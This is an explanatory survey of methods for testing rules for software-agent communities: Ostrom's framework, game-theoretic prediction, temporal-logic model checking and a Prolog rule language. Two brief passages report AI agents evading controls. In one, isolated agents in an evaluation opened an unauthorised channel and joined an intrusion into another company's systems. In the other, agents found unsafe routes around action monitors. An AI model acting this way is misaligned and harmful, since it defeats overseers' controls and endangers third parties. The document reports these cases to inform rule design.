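# Testing Rules for Communities of Software Agents Before Adopting Them

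## What it means to test rules before adopting them

What-if analysis of rules means predicting and judging the outcomes of a proposed rule set before anyone adopts it. A rule set is all the rules in force at once in one setting, such as a fishery or an online marketplace. The people or programs that might be subject to the rules write them down, model how participants would act, and see what outcomes those actions would produce. If they dislike the predicted outcomes, they change the rules and run the model again, before the rules can do any real harm.

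Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, brought the practice to communities of software agents, meaning programs that choose actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. They built a language for writing rules, the Action Situation Language, and an engine that turns the rules into a game. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish two viewpoints in research on cooperation. A researcher can ask how a single agent becomes good at cooperating, or can take the viewpoint of a social planner and ask which arrangements help everyone cooperate. Researchers who test rules, including Montes, Osman and Sierra, take the planner's viewpoint.

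### From a written rule to a score

Suppose a platform lets AI agents book medical appointments for their users, and a few agents grab most of the slots. A what-if analysis would go like this:

1. Describe the setting and the agents: how many slots and agents there are, what each agent wants and what it can do.
2. Write the candidate rules, for instance a cap of two bookings per user, and keep the current rules for comparison.
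3. Predict what the agents will do under each rule set.
4. Derive the distribution of outcomes: every end state that the predicted behaviour can produce, with its probability.
5. Score that distribution, say by the share of users who see a doctor within a week.
6. Revise the rules if the score disappoints, and go round again.

Step 4 is mostly arithmetic. The analyst needs judgement to decide what counts as a rule, how the agents are expected to behave, and what makes an outcome good.

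The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and forest users govern what they share. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) defines rules as shared understandings about enforced prescriptions, which state what people must, must not or may do. A prescription is a rule for Ostrom only if it carries an "or else", with somebody responsible for watching and somebody entitled to punish. A sign asking office workers to wipe the shared microwave has no "or else", so in Ostrom's terms it is a norm. In research on software agents, a norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action, with or without a penalty, and a mere habit is a custom. The software usage is the relevant one for formal models.

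Designers can enforce a rule in two ways. A regimented rule makes the forbidden action impossible, so the booking system returns an error on the third attempt. A sanctioned rule leaves the action possible but attaches a penalty, usually with some chance of detection. Montes and colleagues write a regimented prohibition by deleting the action from the agent's list of options. For a sanctioned prohibition, they keep the action but change its consequences, so that the agent is punished with probability P and otherwise nothing happens. They can write obligations in the same way, since obliging an agent to do one thing amounts to forbidding everything else.

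A prediction that treats a rule as regimented depends on the barrier holding, so regimentation can be less safe than it looks. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An analyst who had entered "no communication" as a regimented rule would have assigned all of this zero probability.

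The behaviour model is the assumption the analyst uses to predict what agents will do under the rules. It may be full compliance, equilibrium play (explained below), learning by trial and error, or live runs of a large language model. *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) says that any such model must specify what resources an actor brings, what the actor values, how it handles information and how it chooses what to do. Economists usually assume an actor who knows everything relevant and maximises its own net return. That assumption predicts well in repeated commodity auctions with secure property rights. For uncertain and complex situations, Ostrom preferred to assume fallible learners, who make mistakes and sometimes improve.

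The remaining element is the evaluation criterion, the measure by which the analyst judges outcomes, such as total welfare, equality, survival or absence of violence. Ostrom discusses six criteria, including efficiency, redistribution to poorer people, accountability and sustainability, and warns that they conflict with each other. For example, if serving one more user of a public facility costs nothing, the efficient price is zero. But then taxes must pay for the facility, and taxes also distort behaviour.

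### Predicting behaviour with a game tree

Much of the formal work predicts behaviour with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An extensive-form game is drawn as a tree of moves and any chance events, with a payoff for each player at every end point.

Ostrom gives a small example, the Snatch Game. Household 1 has ten chickens and Household 2 has ten sacks of potatoes. Each household values a unit of its own produce at 1 and a unit of the other's at 2. Household 1 moves first and may offer to swap five units for five. If it makes no offer, each household keeps goods it values at 10. If it makes an offer, Household 2 can refuse (10 each), trade (15 each), or snatch the five chickens and keep all its potatoes, which leaves Household 1 with 5 and Household 2 with 20.

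Backward induction solves such a tree by starting at the last move and working backwards. At the last move, Household 2 can get 10, 15 or 20, and it snatches because that gets it 20. Household 1 foresees this and makes no offer, since it would get 5 by offering and 10 by not offering, so the households miss a trade that would have helped them both.

Ostrom then adds a judge to whom Household 1 can turn after a theft. The judge must return the chickens and confiscate the thief's potatoes, which leaves Household 1 with 10 and Household 2 with 0. Working backwards again shows that a robbed Household 1 goes to the judge, because it prefers 10 to 5. Household 2 therefore compares 0 from snatching with 15 from trading, and trades, so Household 1 makes the offer. Even this small piece of property law takes seven rules. The prediction also depends on their wording. If the judge *may* punish instead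 of *must*, and happens to be the thief's brother, Household 2 will expect a different payoff from snatching.

The example also separates two ideas of a stable outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for every position a player might reach. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. With the judge in place, trade is one Nash equilibrium. In another, worse one, Household 2 plans to snatch and Household 1 makes no offer, though it would go to the judge if robbed. Household 1 wouldn't gain by making an offer, since it would still end up with 10, and Household 2 loses nothing by planning to snatch, since it never has to carry out the plan. But the plan is not credible, because if Household 1 did make an offer, snatching would leave Household 2 with 0 instead of 15.

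A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out hollow plans like this. It is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can be played as its own game, including the part that begins after an offer. Backward induction finds these equilibria, and here it leaves trade as the only outcome. An analyst who used only Nash equilibrium could not have said whether the judge would make a difference.

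Game trees are practical only for small situations, or for the few decisions that matter most in a large one. Chess has 400 possible positions after one move by each side, and nobody can draw the whole tree.

### A fine in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Montes and colleagues use, each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 3 more by defecting whatever the other does (9 instead of 6 if the other cooperates, 3 instead of 0 if the other defects), so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 3 each.

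Add a sanctioned rule: whoever defects pays a fine *f*, and a monitor catches each defector with probability *q*. The expected fine is *q* times *f*, and one player's expected payoffs become:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | 9 − *qf* | 3 − *qf* |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 6 > 9 − *qf*, and better against a defector when 0 > 3 − *qf*. Both inequalities reduce to *qf* > 3, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does exactly when the expected fine exceeds 3. If the monitor catches one defector in four, the fine must be above 12. If an agent can lose no more than a posted deposit of 10, no fine is large enough unless the monitor catches more than 30 per cent of defectors.

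A fine below the threshold fails to deter defection and lowers the players' expected payoffs. If *f* = 8, *q* = 1/4 and the monitor checks each player independently, the expected fine for defecting is 2, so both players still defect. There is a 9/16 chance that neither is caught (joint payoff 6), a 6/16 chance that one is caught (joint payoff −2) and a 1/16 chance that both are caught (joint payoff −10). If the fines benefit nobody, expected total welfare is 2, down from 6 with no rule. Doubling the fine to 16 changes the prediction to mutual cooperation, with total welfare of 12 and no fines to collect. A regimented ban on defecting would also achieve 12, without a monitor, provided that the ban holds.

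There is a single threshold because the gain from defecting happens to be 3 whether the other player cooperates or defects. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 3 to 5, an expected fine of 4 still deters a player who expects the other to cooperate, but not one who expects the other to defect. The game then has two equilibria, one good and one bad, and the analyst cannot tell from the rule alone which will occur.

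The calculation also treats *q* as fixed. In a chapter written with Sue Crawford, Ostrom makes the monitor a player too, with its own costs. If the monitor is rewarded only for catching defectors, it earns nothing when everyone cooperates, so it stops watching and defection becomes profitable again. Steady cooperation then requires either players who dislike cheating for its own sake or a monitor with some motive beyond the reward. Monitoring is easier for a platform that logs every action automatically than for a village that pays a forest guard, though logging messages does not identify which of them were collusion.

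### Ostrom's framework

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players, options and payoffs are given. Someone governing a real setting needs to know where those come from and which of them a rule can change. Ostrom and colleagues at Indiana University developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework for that purpose.

Ostrom's framework begins with three inputs: the physical conditions, the attributes of the community, and the rules. Together they shape what Ostrom calls an action situation, a setting in which participants in given roles choose actions that jointly produce outcomes. An observer then judges the outcomes by some criterion. An action situation has seven parts, and Ostrom matches each with a type of rule that acts on it directly. The questions below concern a fishery, a typical common-pool resource, meaning a shared resource that is hard to keep people out of and that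 shrinks as they take from it.

| Part of the situation | Question to ask in a fishery | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who fishes here, and how many? | Boundary |
| Positions | Is there a guard or a chair? | Position |
| Actions | Which gear and seasons are open to them? | Choice |
| Potential outcomes | Which waters and stocks can they affect? | Scope |
| Control | Do fishers decide alone or need permission? | Aggregation |
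| Information | What do they know about the stock and each other? | Information |
| Costs and benefits | What does a catch earn, and a violation cost? | Payoff |

The fine in the prisoner's dilemma is a payoff rule, and a regimented ban is a choice rule. The effect of changing one rule depends on the rest of the configuration. For example, a heavy fine does nothing if no position rule creates a guard and nobody else keeps watch, because *q* is then zero.

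Montes and colleagues concentrate on rules because a community can rewrite its regulations quickly, but cannot soon move its fishing grounds or change who its members are. They model the laws of nature as default rules that no one can repeal, and let human regulations override the defaults only where people have a choice. Other rules determine who may propose changes to the regulations and who decides on them. Ostrom places this process at a separate, collective-choice level above everyday operations.

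### Why the host of a platform works on the rules

The same reasoning applies to platforms where AI agents interact. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes populations in which each agent pursues its own user's goals under constraints set by the host. The host did not train the agents and usually cannot inspect or retrain them, but it can cap how much any agent takes, put requests in a priority queue, penalise misinformation, or delay the release of aggregate positions in a prediction market so that agents do not herd. Checking the agents one at a time would be a poor substitute for testing such rules on the group, because Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents.

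*Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, argues that a host who lets agents interact without restriction or moderation has made a decision about safety, and that courts can assess that decision under the ordinary duty of care. It compares this to a developer's decision to leave out content filters. A host may have good reasons to restrict automated accounts, such as fraud or system load, but *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a blanket ban on users' agents can also shield the host from competition. A what-if analysis that scores rules by the host's revenue may therefore favour a different rule set from one that scores them by users' welfare.

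Ostrom's case for working on rules needs amending for platforms, because the host doesn't control the attributes of the community and they can change overnight when users switch to a new model, whereas a fishing village keeps roughly the same members from one season to the next. A test result therefore describes only the population that the host tested. Törnberg adds that agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways, so lessons from human institutions are only a starting point. Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under alternative rules, holding models, tasks and resources roughly constant, and revising the rules based on the results. This is a research programme, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

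### Testing a rule set and searching for the best one

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) gives language-model traders identical values and costs and changes only the rules of exchange. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) likewise keeps the agents identical and varies only the formal mechanism. Both test rule sets that people wrote beforehand. Such tests can rank those rule sets but can't reveal a better rule that nobody thought to write down.

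An algorithm can instead propose rules and search for the highest score, as researchers have done with taxes. Ostrom thought that resource users, officials and analysts could not search every combination of rules for the best one. Field studies of shared resources had found eight formulas for dividing the harvest and fourteen bases for applying them. These make 112 possible choice rules, without counting the other six types of rule or how the types interact. Ostrom therefore saw every reform as an experiment based on partial analysis.

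Computers can test far more combinations of rules than a village council can, but someone still has to decide which rules the search may consider and how to score them. A search also depends more on the behaviour model than a test of three or four candidates does, because the rule set with the best predicted outcome among thousands may be the one where the prediction is most wrong.

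## Checking rules for shared equipment with temporal logic

Around 1990, the Gofer project at Stanford University planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots programmed by different people. No single programmer could foresee every encounter between the robots, and robots that negotiated at every corner would have little time for anything else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed, first in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and then in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), that the designers instead fix a few constraints in advance, such as keeping to the right. Each programmer could then rely on everyone else's robots to obey these constraints, which they called social laws.

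They designed traffic laws for *m* robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares, where two robots on the same square count as a collision. Their first law sends every robot round one fixed loop that passes through every square. This prevents collisions, but a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to go all the way round, which takes 9,999 moves on a 100-by-100 grid. The second law assumes that robots can see the neighbouring squares. It lays a coarse network of one-way roads over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. If *m* grows no faster than the square root of *n*, a robot can complete a trip in *t* + 2*n* time units, plus a term that becomes negligible next to *n* on large grids, where *t* is the time the trip would take with no other robots present. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty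 grid, and the robots still choose their own routes.

In the general model for finding such laws by computer, a designer picks out the states that matter, such as "at the loading dock" and "at the workbench". A law is useful if an agent that obeys it can always get from any of these states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail because it is so loose that other agents can block the way, or so strict that the agent has too few moves left. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which roughly means that a computer can quickly check a proposed law, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if each state has few relevant moves, only a handful of states matter, and short, predictable plans connect them. Designers also need to solve it only once, before the robots start work.

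The difficulty persists in much simpler settings. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, imagine three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that gives each factory its own day bans six of the nine possible dumpings, but it is enough to ban factory *a* from dumping on day 1, *b* on day 2 and *c* on day 3. Shi and Naumov proved that finding the law with the fewest bans is NP-hard even when all agents act only once and at the same moment, though known algorithms can approximate it. If the government only wants somebody to hold responsible whenever the fish die, it needs just one ban, which stops *a* from dumping on day 1. If the fish then die, either *a* broke the law, or *b* and *c* are responsible because each could have dumped safely on day 1.

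Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys. They left open how vulnerable a society would be to agents that don't.

### A rule set as a list of forbidden moves

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, took up that question. They represent a community as a Kripke structure, a map of every state the system can be in, with an arrow for every possible move. In symbols, K = ⟨S, s₀, R, Ag, α, V⟩:

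| Symbol | Meaning | In the equipment example below |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Who holds what, and whose turn it is |
| s₀ | The starting state | Nobody holds anything, and it is *a*'s turn |
| R | The transitions, each a pair of states (s, s′) with a move from s to s′ | *b* picks up a scanner |
| Ag | The agents | *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* |
| α | The label that assigns each transition to the agent who makes it | That pick-up belongs to *b* |
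| V | The facts that are true in each state | "*b* holds a scanner" |

A rule set, η (eta), is the set of transitions it forbids. It must leave at least one legal transition out of every state, so that nobody gets stuck. K † η is the system without the forbidden transitions. If only the members of a group C comply, the analyst deletes only their forbidden transitions and writes K † (η ↾ C). The rules are then regimented for the members of C, while everyone else may take any transition in the model.

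The objective, φ (phi), is a formula in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), a temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about what happens over time. Its symbols come in pairs. The first is A for all futures or E for at least one. The second is □ for always, ◇ for sooner or later, ○ for the next step, or U for "until". For example, A◇p means that p will come true sooner or later whatever anyone does, and E□p means that p could stay true for ever. K ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the starting state of K.

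To test a rule set η, the analyst checks whether the formula φ holds in the map K once the rules are applied, written K † η ⊨ φ. A program called a model checker can check this in time polynomial in the size of the map and the formula.

### Four agents and six pieces of equipment

Four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. They take turns in that order. Under house rules that apply throughout, each agent takes only what it needs, holds at most one item of each kind, picks up at most one new item per turn, and never passes up a useful item that is free. Ågotnes and colleagues also tacitly assume that agents keep what they have until they have everything they need.

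The rule under test, η₁, requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release all of it on its next turn. Write happy(*i*) for "agent *i* holds everything it needs at the same time", and ∧ for "and". The objective is

φ₁ = A□ (A◇happy(*a*) ∧ A◇happy(*b*) ∧ A◇happy(*c*) ∧ A◇happy(*d*)).

In words, at every point in every possible future, each agent will eventually hold everything it needs, so serving each agent only once is not enough.

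If either *a* or *b* does not comply, it can take the printer and keep it forever, and the other never gets to print. Any group whose compliance guarantees the objective must therefore include both.

The rule still fails if only *a* and *b* comply. Suppose *a* takes a PC, *b* takes the printer, and *c* and *d* take a scanner each. In the next round *c* also takes a PC. Now *c* and *d* have all they need, and since neither complies, both keep their equipment. Agent *b* waits for ever for a scanner. It can keep the printer while it waits, because the rule applies only to agents with a full set, so *a* never gets the printer.

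If *c* also complies, the jam disappears. Agent *d* can keep one scanner forever, but not two. Only *a* and *c* want a PC and there are three PCs, so *c* can always complete its set, and it returns the second scanner on its next turn. Then *b* can complete its own set and release the printer to *a*.

Adding *d* instead of *c* also works. Agent *c* can now keep a scanner and a PC, which leaves one scanner for *b* and *d* to share. Since *d* needs nothing else, it returns the scanner one round after taking it, and *b* can then take it.

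### Who has to comply, and how many

A coalition C is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not anyone else does. Formally, K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ must be true for every group C′ that contains C. Here {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *d*} are both sufficient. A coalition is *necessary* if the objective holds only when all its members comply. The coalition {*a*, *b*} is necessary but not sufficient.

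Ågotnes and colleagues also define the resilience of a rule set as the largest number *k* such that the objective is still met whichever *k* agents defect. (When they call a rule set "*k*-robust", *k* is the number of agents who must comply.) The equipment rule has a resilience of 0, because a single defection by *a* or *b* can make it fail. If *a* leaves the conference, compliance by any two of the remaining three agents is enough, so the resilience rises to 1. If all four agents are present but each wants only a PC, the resilience is 2, because even if two defectors hoard two of the three PCs, the other two agents can share the third.

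A single number can be misleading, though. Either *c* or *d* can defect alone without doing any harm, yet a value of zero suggests a hopelessly fragile rule. The rule works exactly when *a* and *b* comply and at least one of *c* and *d* does too. The 2009 paper includes a logic, Norm Compliance CTL, for writing down and checking such conditions. It is intended for safety arguments, for instance that a plant will not overheat as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works too. The host of a platform could use the condition to identify the agents worth watching, which here are the two that use the printer.

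A rule that works when C complies may stop working when more agents comply, depending on its objective. Each new complier deletes transitions, which can only remove futures. An objective that holds in all futures therefore still holds in those that are left. But an objective of the form "it is possible that" needs at least one suitable future, and the next complier may remove the last one.

Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with an odd objective, E□¬happy(*b*), which means that it is possible for *b* to stay unhappy for ever (¬ means "not"). The objective holds if only *b* complies, since *a* can keep the printer, but fails once *a* and *c* comply too. A more natural case would be a clinic that wants an urgent patient always to have some way of getting an appointment. If the only way is for another patient's agent to give up its slot late, and a new rule forbids late changes, the urgent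 patient can get an appointment only if somebody ignores the rule.

For this reason, checking that the objective holds when exactly C complies does not establish that C is sufficient. In the worst case the analyst must also consider every larger group, and with 30 agents outside C there are more than a billion of them. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that deciding whether a coalition is sufficient is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show quickly that a coalition is not sufficient, but no known method quickly confirms in every case that it is. Finding a rule set for which a given group of reliable agents would be sufficient is harder still. In the useful special case where the objective uses only "on all futures", as φ₁ does, one run of the model checker with C complying is enough to determine whether C is sufficient.

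Even one run can take a lot of computation, because the map grows quickly. Under the house rules, the conference has 3 ways to allocate the printer, 7 for the scanners and 4 for the PCs, ignoring which of the identical scanners or PCs an agent holds. With four possible turns, that makes 336 states. Adding one more agent that needs two kinds of item can almost quadruple the number of states.

Analysts can describe the map of states compactly instead of drawing it, but checking rules against it can still take a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts, for example, can describe over a billion states. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduces Normative Temporal Logic, which replaces CTL's A and E with "obligatory under rule set η" and "permitted under rule set η". An analyst can then compare several rule sets within one formula. The difficulty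 of checking a formula depends on whether the analyst lists the states one by one or describes them symbolically, and on whether the rule sets named in the formula are given in advance. It ranges from P-complete, which can be done in polynomial time, to EXPTIME-hard, where the time needed can grow exponentially.

### Compliance as a game

So far the analyst has specified which agents comply. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) let each agent choose whether to comply before the system starts. Each agent has a list of goals, written in CTL and ranked from least to most desired. Its utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees, and its payoff is the change in its utility compared with having no rules.

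The example has two agents and one resource. At each step, the current holder may keep the resource or hand it over. Goal 4 on each agent's list is that it always remains *possible* to get the resource again. Goal 6 is that the agent is *sure* to get it again and again, and goal 7 adds the option of keeping it for good. Without rules, each agent has a utility of 4. The proposed rule requires the holder to hand the resource over at once. If both agents comply, each reaches 6, a gain of 2. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 reaches 7 and agent 1 stays at 4.

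| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer universal compliance to having no rule. But an agent that expects the other to comply gains by defecting (3 instead of 2), so universal compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. The game is nearly the prisoner's dilemma, except that an agent facing a defector loses nothing by complying.

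Ågotnes and colleagues call a rule set a Nash implementation when universal compliance is an equilibrium. An analyst can easily check this by comparing each agent's utility if everyone complies with its utility if it alone defects. Deciding whether any such rule set exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. The utilities are only ranks, so an analyst cannot add them to get total welfare, but can still check whether another rule set would make every agent better off.

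Other work on social laws has addressed the same weakness. Tennenholtz (1998), in *Stable social laws*, studied laws that would be irrational to break. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) finds it paradoxical that a self-interested agent would obey a law that lowers its own returns, and treats choosing a law as designing an auction. Penalties are the more familiar remedy, but Ågotnes and colleagues point out that violations can be hard to detect and that it is difficult to punish someone across a national border. Some agents will also defect against their own interests, because a message got lost or they are running malicious code. Coalition analysis is still useful in those cases because it does not depend on why an agent defects.

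### What a proof covers

A successful check covers every path in the model. A simulation of the conference might run for weeks without *c* and *d* taking both scanners at the wrong moment, but a model checker would find that path on the first attempt. This gives model checking an advantage over sampling when failures are rare and serious.

Model checking can also expose differences between the rule a designer intended and the rule as written. In the equipment example, the transitions as defined allow *b* to pick up the printer and put down its scanner in the same turn, then do the reverse on the next. Agent *b* could repeat this for ever without holding both, so the objective would fail even with all four agents complying with every rule. For the proof to succeed, the designer has to turn the tacit assumption that agents hold on to what they have into another rule.

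The guarantee does not account for likelihood. A path on which *b* starves counts against the rule set equally whether it would happen daily or once in a century, so the check can reject a rule that would work well in practice. "Sooner or later" also has no deadline, so an agent served after a million turns still meets the guarantee. Probabilistic versions of temporal logic exist, but researchers have seldom applied them to agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe plans for such agents and classified only one as probabilistic.

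A proof also cannot cover moves the analyst left out. If the map had no arrow for the unauthorised channel that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026, a proof based on it would have been valid but useless. The map also leaves out incentives unless the analyst adds goals, as in the game above. A sufficient coalition is reassuring only if there is some reason to think its members will comply.

In *Playing with Norms*, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014) object to representing rules as a list of forbidden moves for each agent, because such a list cannot express a rule that depends on what others are doing at the same moment. Their example is a jazz trio whose concert begins only if one player takes the piano, one the bass and one the drums, no matter who plays what. Their alternative can forbid combinations of actions. They also show that checking becomes tractable in the number of agents if the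 agents are interchangeable, meaning that only the number choosing each action affects what happens next. This result might suit a platform with thousands of similar bots, but it would not apply to the conference as modelled, where it matters whether *a* or *b* takes the printer.

### Formal checks for language-model agents

The current tool most similar to the 2009 method is *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), which checks workflows. Developers often arrange language-model agents in a graph where, for example, one node classifies an email, another drafts a reply and a third sends it. *Agentproof* extracts this graph automatically from four common software frameworks and checks it against temporal rules, such as requiring human review between two sensitive actions. It turns each rule into a small automaton that enters a failure state when a sequence of steps breaks the rule.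 It then searches all combinations of graph node and automaton state, which covers every path without running the agents. It doesn't need to predict what the language model will choose, because it treats every branch as possible.

Of 18 workflows that the researchers built as a benchmark, 27 per cent had structural defects such as dead ends, and 55 per cent violated a requirement for human approval. These percentages show what the tool can detect, not how common such faults are in real systems. Checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The check does not cover what the models write, and its guarantee no longer holds if an agent joins the workflow at run time and nobody checks the new graph. The check also requires a workflow graph, which a single company's email assistant has but a marketplace where strangers' agents meet usually does not.

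The link to the older theory is still weak for those open settings. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses full model checking to verify whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. It instead checks individual messages as they pass, which is fast enough for live use but does not show what holds across all possible negotiations.

Someone also has to write the formulas. Language models could help by translating plain-language rules, but if a translation is wrong, the resulting proof doesn't apply to the intended rule. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Their survey's main search ended in May 2026, so newer models may do better. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) provides a dataset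 and models for translating into a logic that can express what a coalition can bring about, and passes the resulting formulas directly to a model checker. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a formal specification, then writes checking code and a proof in the language Lean that the code matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict.

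Most enforcement for language-model agents applies to single actions while the agent is running. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. Monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In the terms of the 2009 model, the monitors had removed many of the bad arrows, but nobody had tested whether φ held on the arrows that remained.

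## From written rules to a game tree: the Action Situation Language

An analyst who checks rules with temporal logic has to map out the possible moves and decide which agents will comply. *Enabling Game-Theoretical Analysis of Social Rules* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2021) presents a way to automate both tasks. The analyst writes the rules in the paper's Action Situation Language. A program then derives the possible moves, arranges them as an extensive-form game and computes what self-interested players would do.

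### Three files and four types of rule

Montes and colleagues built the language on Prolog, in which a program is a list of facts and of conditions under which further facts follow. A description of a setting has three files, one for each of Ostrom's inputs:

- `agents.pl` lists who might take part, with any attributes that matter, such as age.
- `states.pl` describes the physical setting, the facts that hold at the start, the conditions that end the interaction, and the facts that cannot be true together. For example, an agent can't be in two places at once.
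- `rules.pl` contains the rules.

Each rule has a label for the setting, a type, a priority number and a content of the form "if *condition* then *consequence* where *constraints*". There are four types, shown here for the platform on which AI agents book medical appointments:

| Type | What it determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which agents take part | Agents with a verified user may join |
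| Position | Which roles they have | Every participant is a booker |
| Choice | Which actions a role has | A booker can request a slot |
| Control | What the actions lead to | If two bookers request the same slot, each has an even chance of getting it |

Actions belong to roles, so a participant without a role cannot act. Only control rules can involve chance or several agents' actions at once.

Ostrom's framework has seven types of rule. Montes and colleagues cover costs and benefits with control rules, which can add to a player's running total. Control rules also cover potential outcomes, because they determine which states can follow from which. The language has no counterpart to Ostrom's information rules.

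### Writing a ban and a fine

On the booking platform, a default rule and a cap of two bookings would look like this:

```
rule(clinic, choice, 0,
     if role(A, booker) then can(A, book)
     where []).

rule(clinic, choice, 1,
     if role(A, booker) then ~can(A, book)
     where [bookings(A, N), N >= 2]).
```

The number after the type is the rule's priority. Default rules, which describe the unregulated situation, have priority 0, and regulations have higher numbers. The tilde (~) cancels a consequence of a lower-priority rule. An agent with one booking triggers only the default rule and can book again. An agent with two bookings triggers both rules, and the cap overrides the default. The cap is a regimented rule because it removes booking from the agent's options.

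The program accepts a threshold and ignores every rule whose priority is above it, so the analyst can compare the situation with and without the cap by running the same files with thresholds of 1 and 0. But if a newer proposal has priority 2, a threshold of 2 also includes the older proposal at priority 1. To test the newer proposal alone, the analyst must delete the older one or write another rule to cancel it.

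A sanctioned rule is a control rule, because it leaves the action available and changes what follows. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with a monitor who catches one defector in four, it could be:

```
rule(pd, control, 1,
     if does(P, defect)
     then [fined(P, yes) withProb 0.25,
           fined(P, no) withProb 0.75]
     where []).
```

This rule records only whether the player has to pay. The analyst, not the program, attaches payoffs to the end points of the finished game, subtracting, say, 16 from the payoff of anyone with a fine.

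A rule that directly changes a player's running total needs more care. Suppose a new rule rewards cooperation by setting a higher total for the cooperating player, and Alice cooperates while Bob defects. The default rule for that pair of moves sets both players' totals, so it conflicts with the new rule over Alice's total, and the program discards the whole default rule. Bob then keeps his old total when he should have gained 9. To avoid this, the analyst has to state both totals in the new rule.

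### From the rules to a tree

The program that does this work is what Montes and colleagues call the game engine. It proceeds as follows:

1. It applies the boundary rules to find the participants and the position rules to give them roles.
2. It collects the facts that hold at the start. These make up the first state.
3. It applies the choice rules to find what each participant can do in that state, and adds one level of branches per participant.
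4. For every combination of actions, it applies the control rules to find the next state. If chance is involved, it adds a branch for each possible result, with its probability.
5. It treats each new state as the start of another round and returns to step 3, until the interaction ends or reaches a maximum number of rounds that the analyst has set.

Steps 3 and 4 produce one round, in which each participant acts at most once and all act simultaneously. A tree must place one player's move above the other's, so the engine groups the second player's positions into an information set, a set of positions the player cannot tell apart when choosing.

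The engine resolves conflicts each time it applies the rules. For boundary, position and choice rules, it sorts the consequences by priority, works down the list, and skips any consequence that a higher-priority rule has already cancelled. For control rules, it starts again from the highest priority and skips a rule if any of its consequences is incompatible with those already accepted. If two rules are compatible, both take effect and the engine multiplies their probabilities. Finally, it copies every fact from the old state that is compatible with the new one, so a rule only has to specify what changes.

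When both players defect under the fine above, the default payoff rule and the two players' fines are compatible, so the engine creates four next states, one for each combination of fined and unfined players. In all four states, each total rises by 3.

The engine rejects a control rule whose probabilities do not add up to 1, but it assumes that no two rules of the same type and priority contradict each other. If two do, the result can depend on their order in the file, so a community could adopt a rule set based on a prediction that would change if someone reordered the rules.

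### Solving and scoring the tree

The engine outputs a tree, and the analyst still needs a behaviour model to predict how people will move through it. The language works with any model that applies to extensive-form games. The published code finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, one round at a time. It turns each of the last rounds into a payoff table, finds a Nash equilibrium in it, and replaces the round with the players' expected payoffs from that equilibrium. It then repeats these steps one round earlier, until it reaches the first round.

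The resulting strategies give a probability for every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the end state it leads to. Montes and colleagues then judge the rule set by the expected value of an evaluation criterion:

E[f] = Σ P(z) · f(z)

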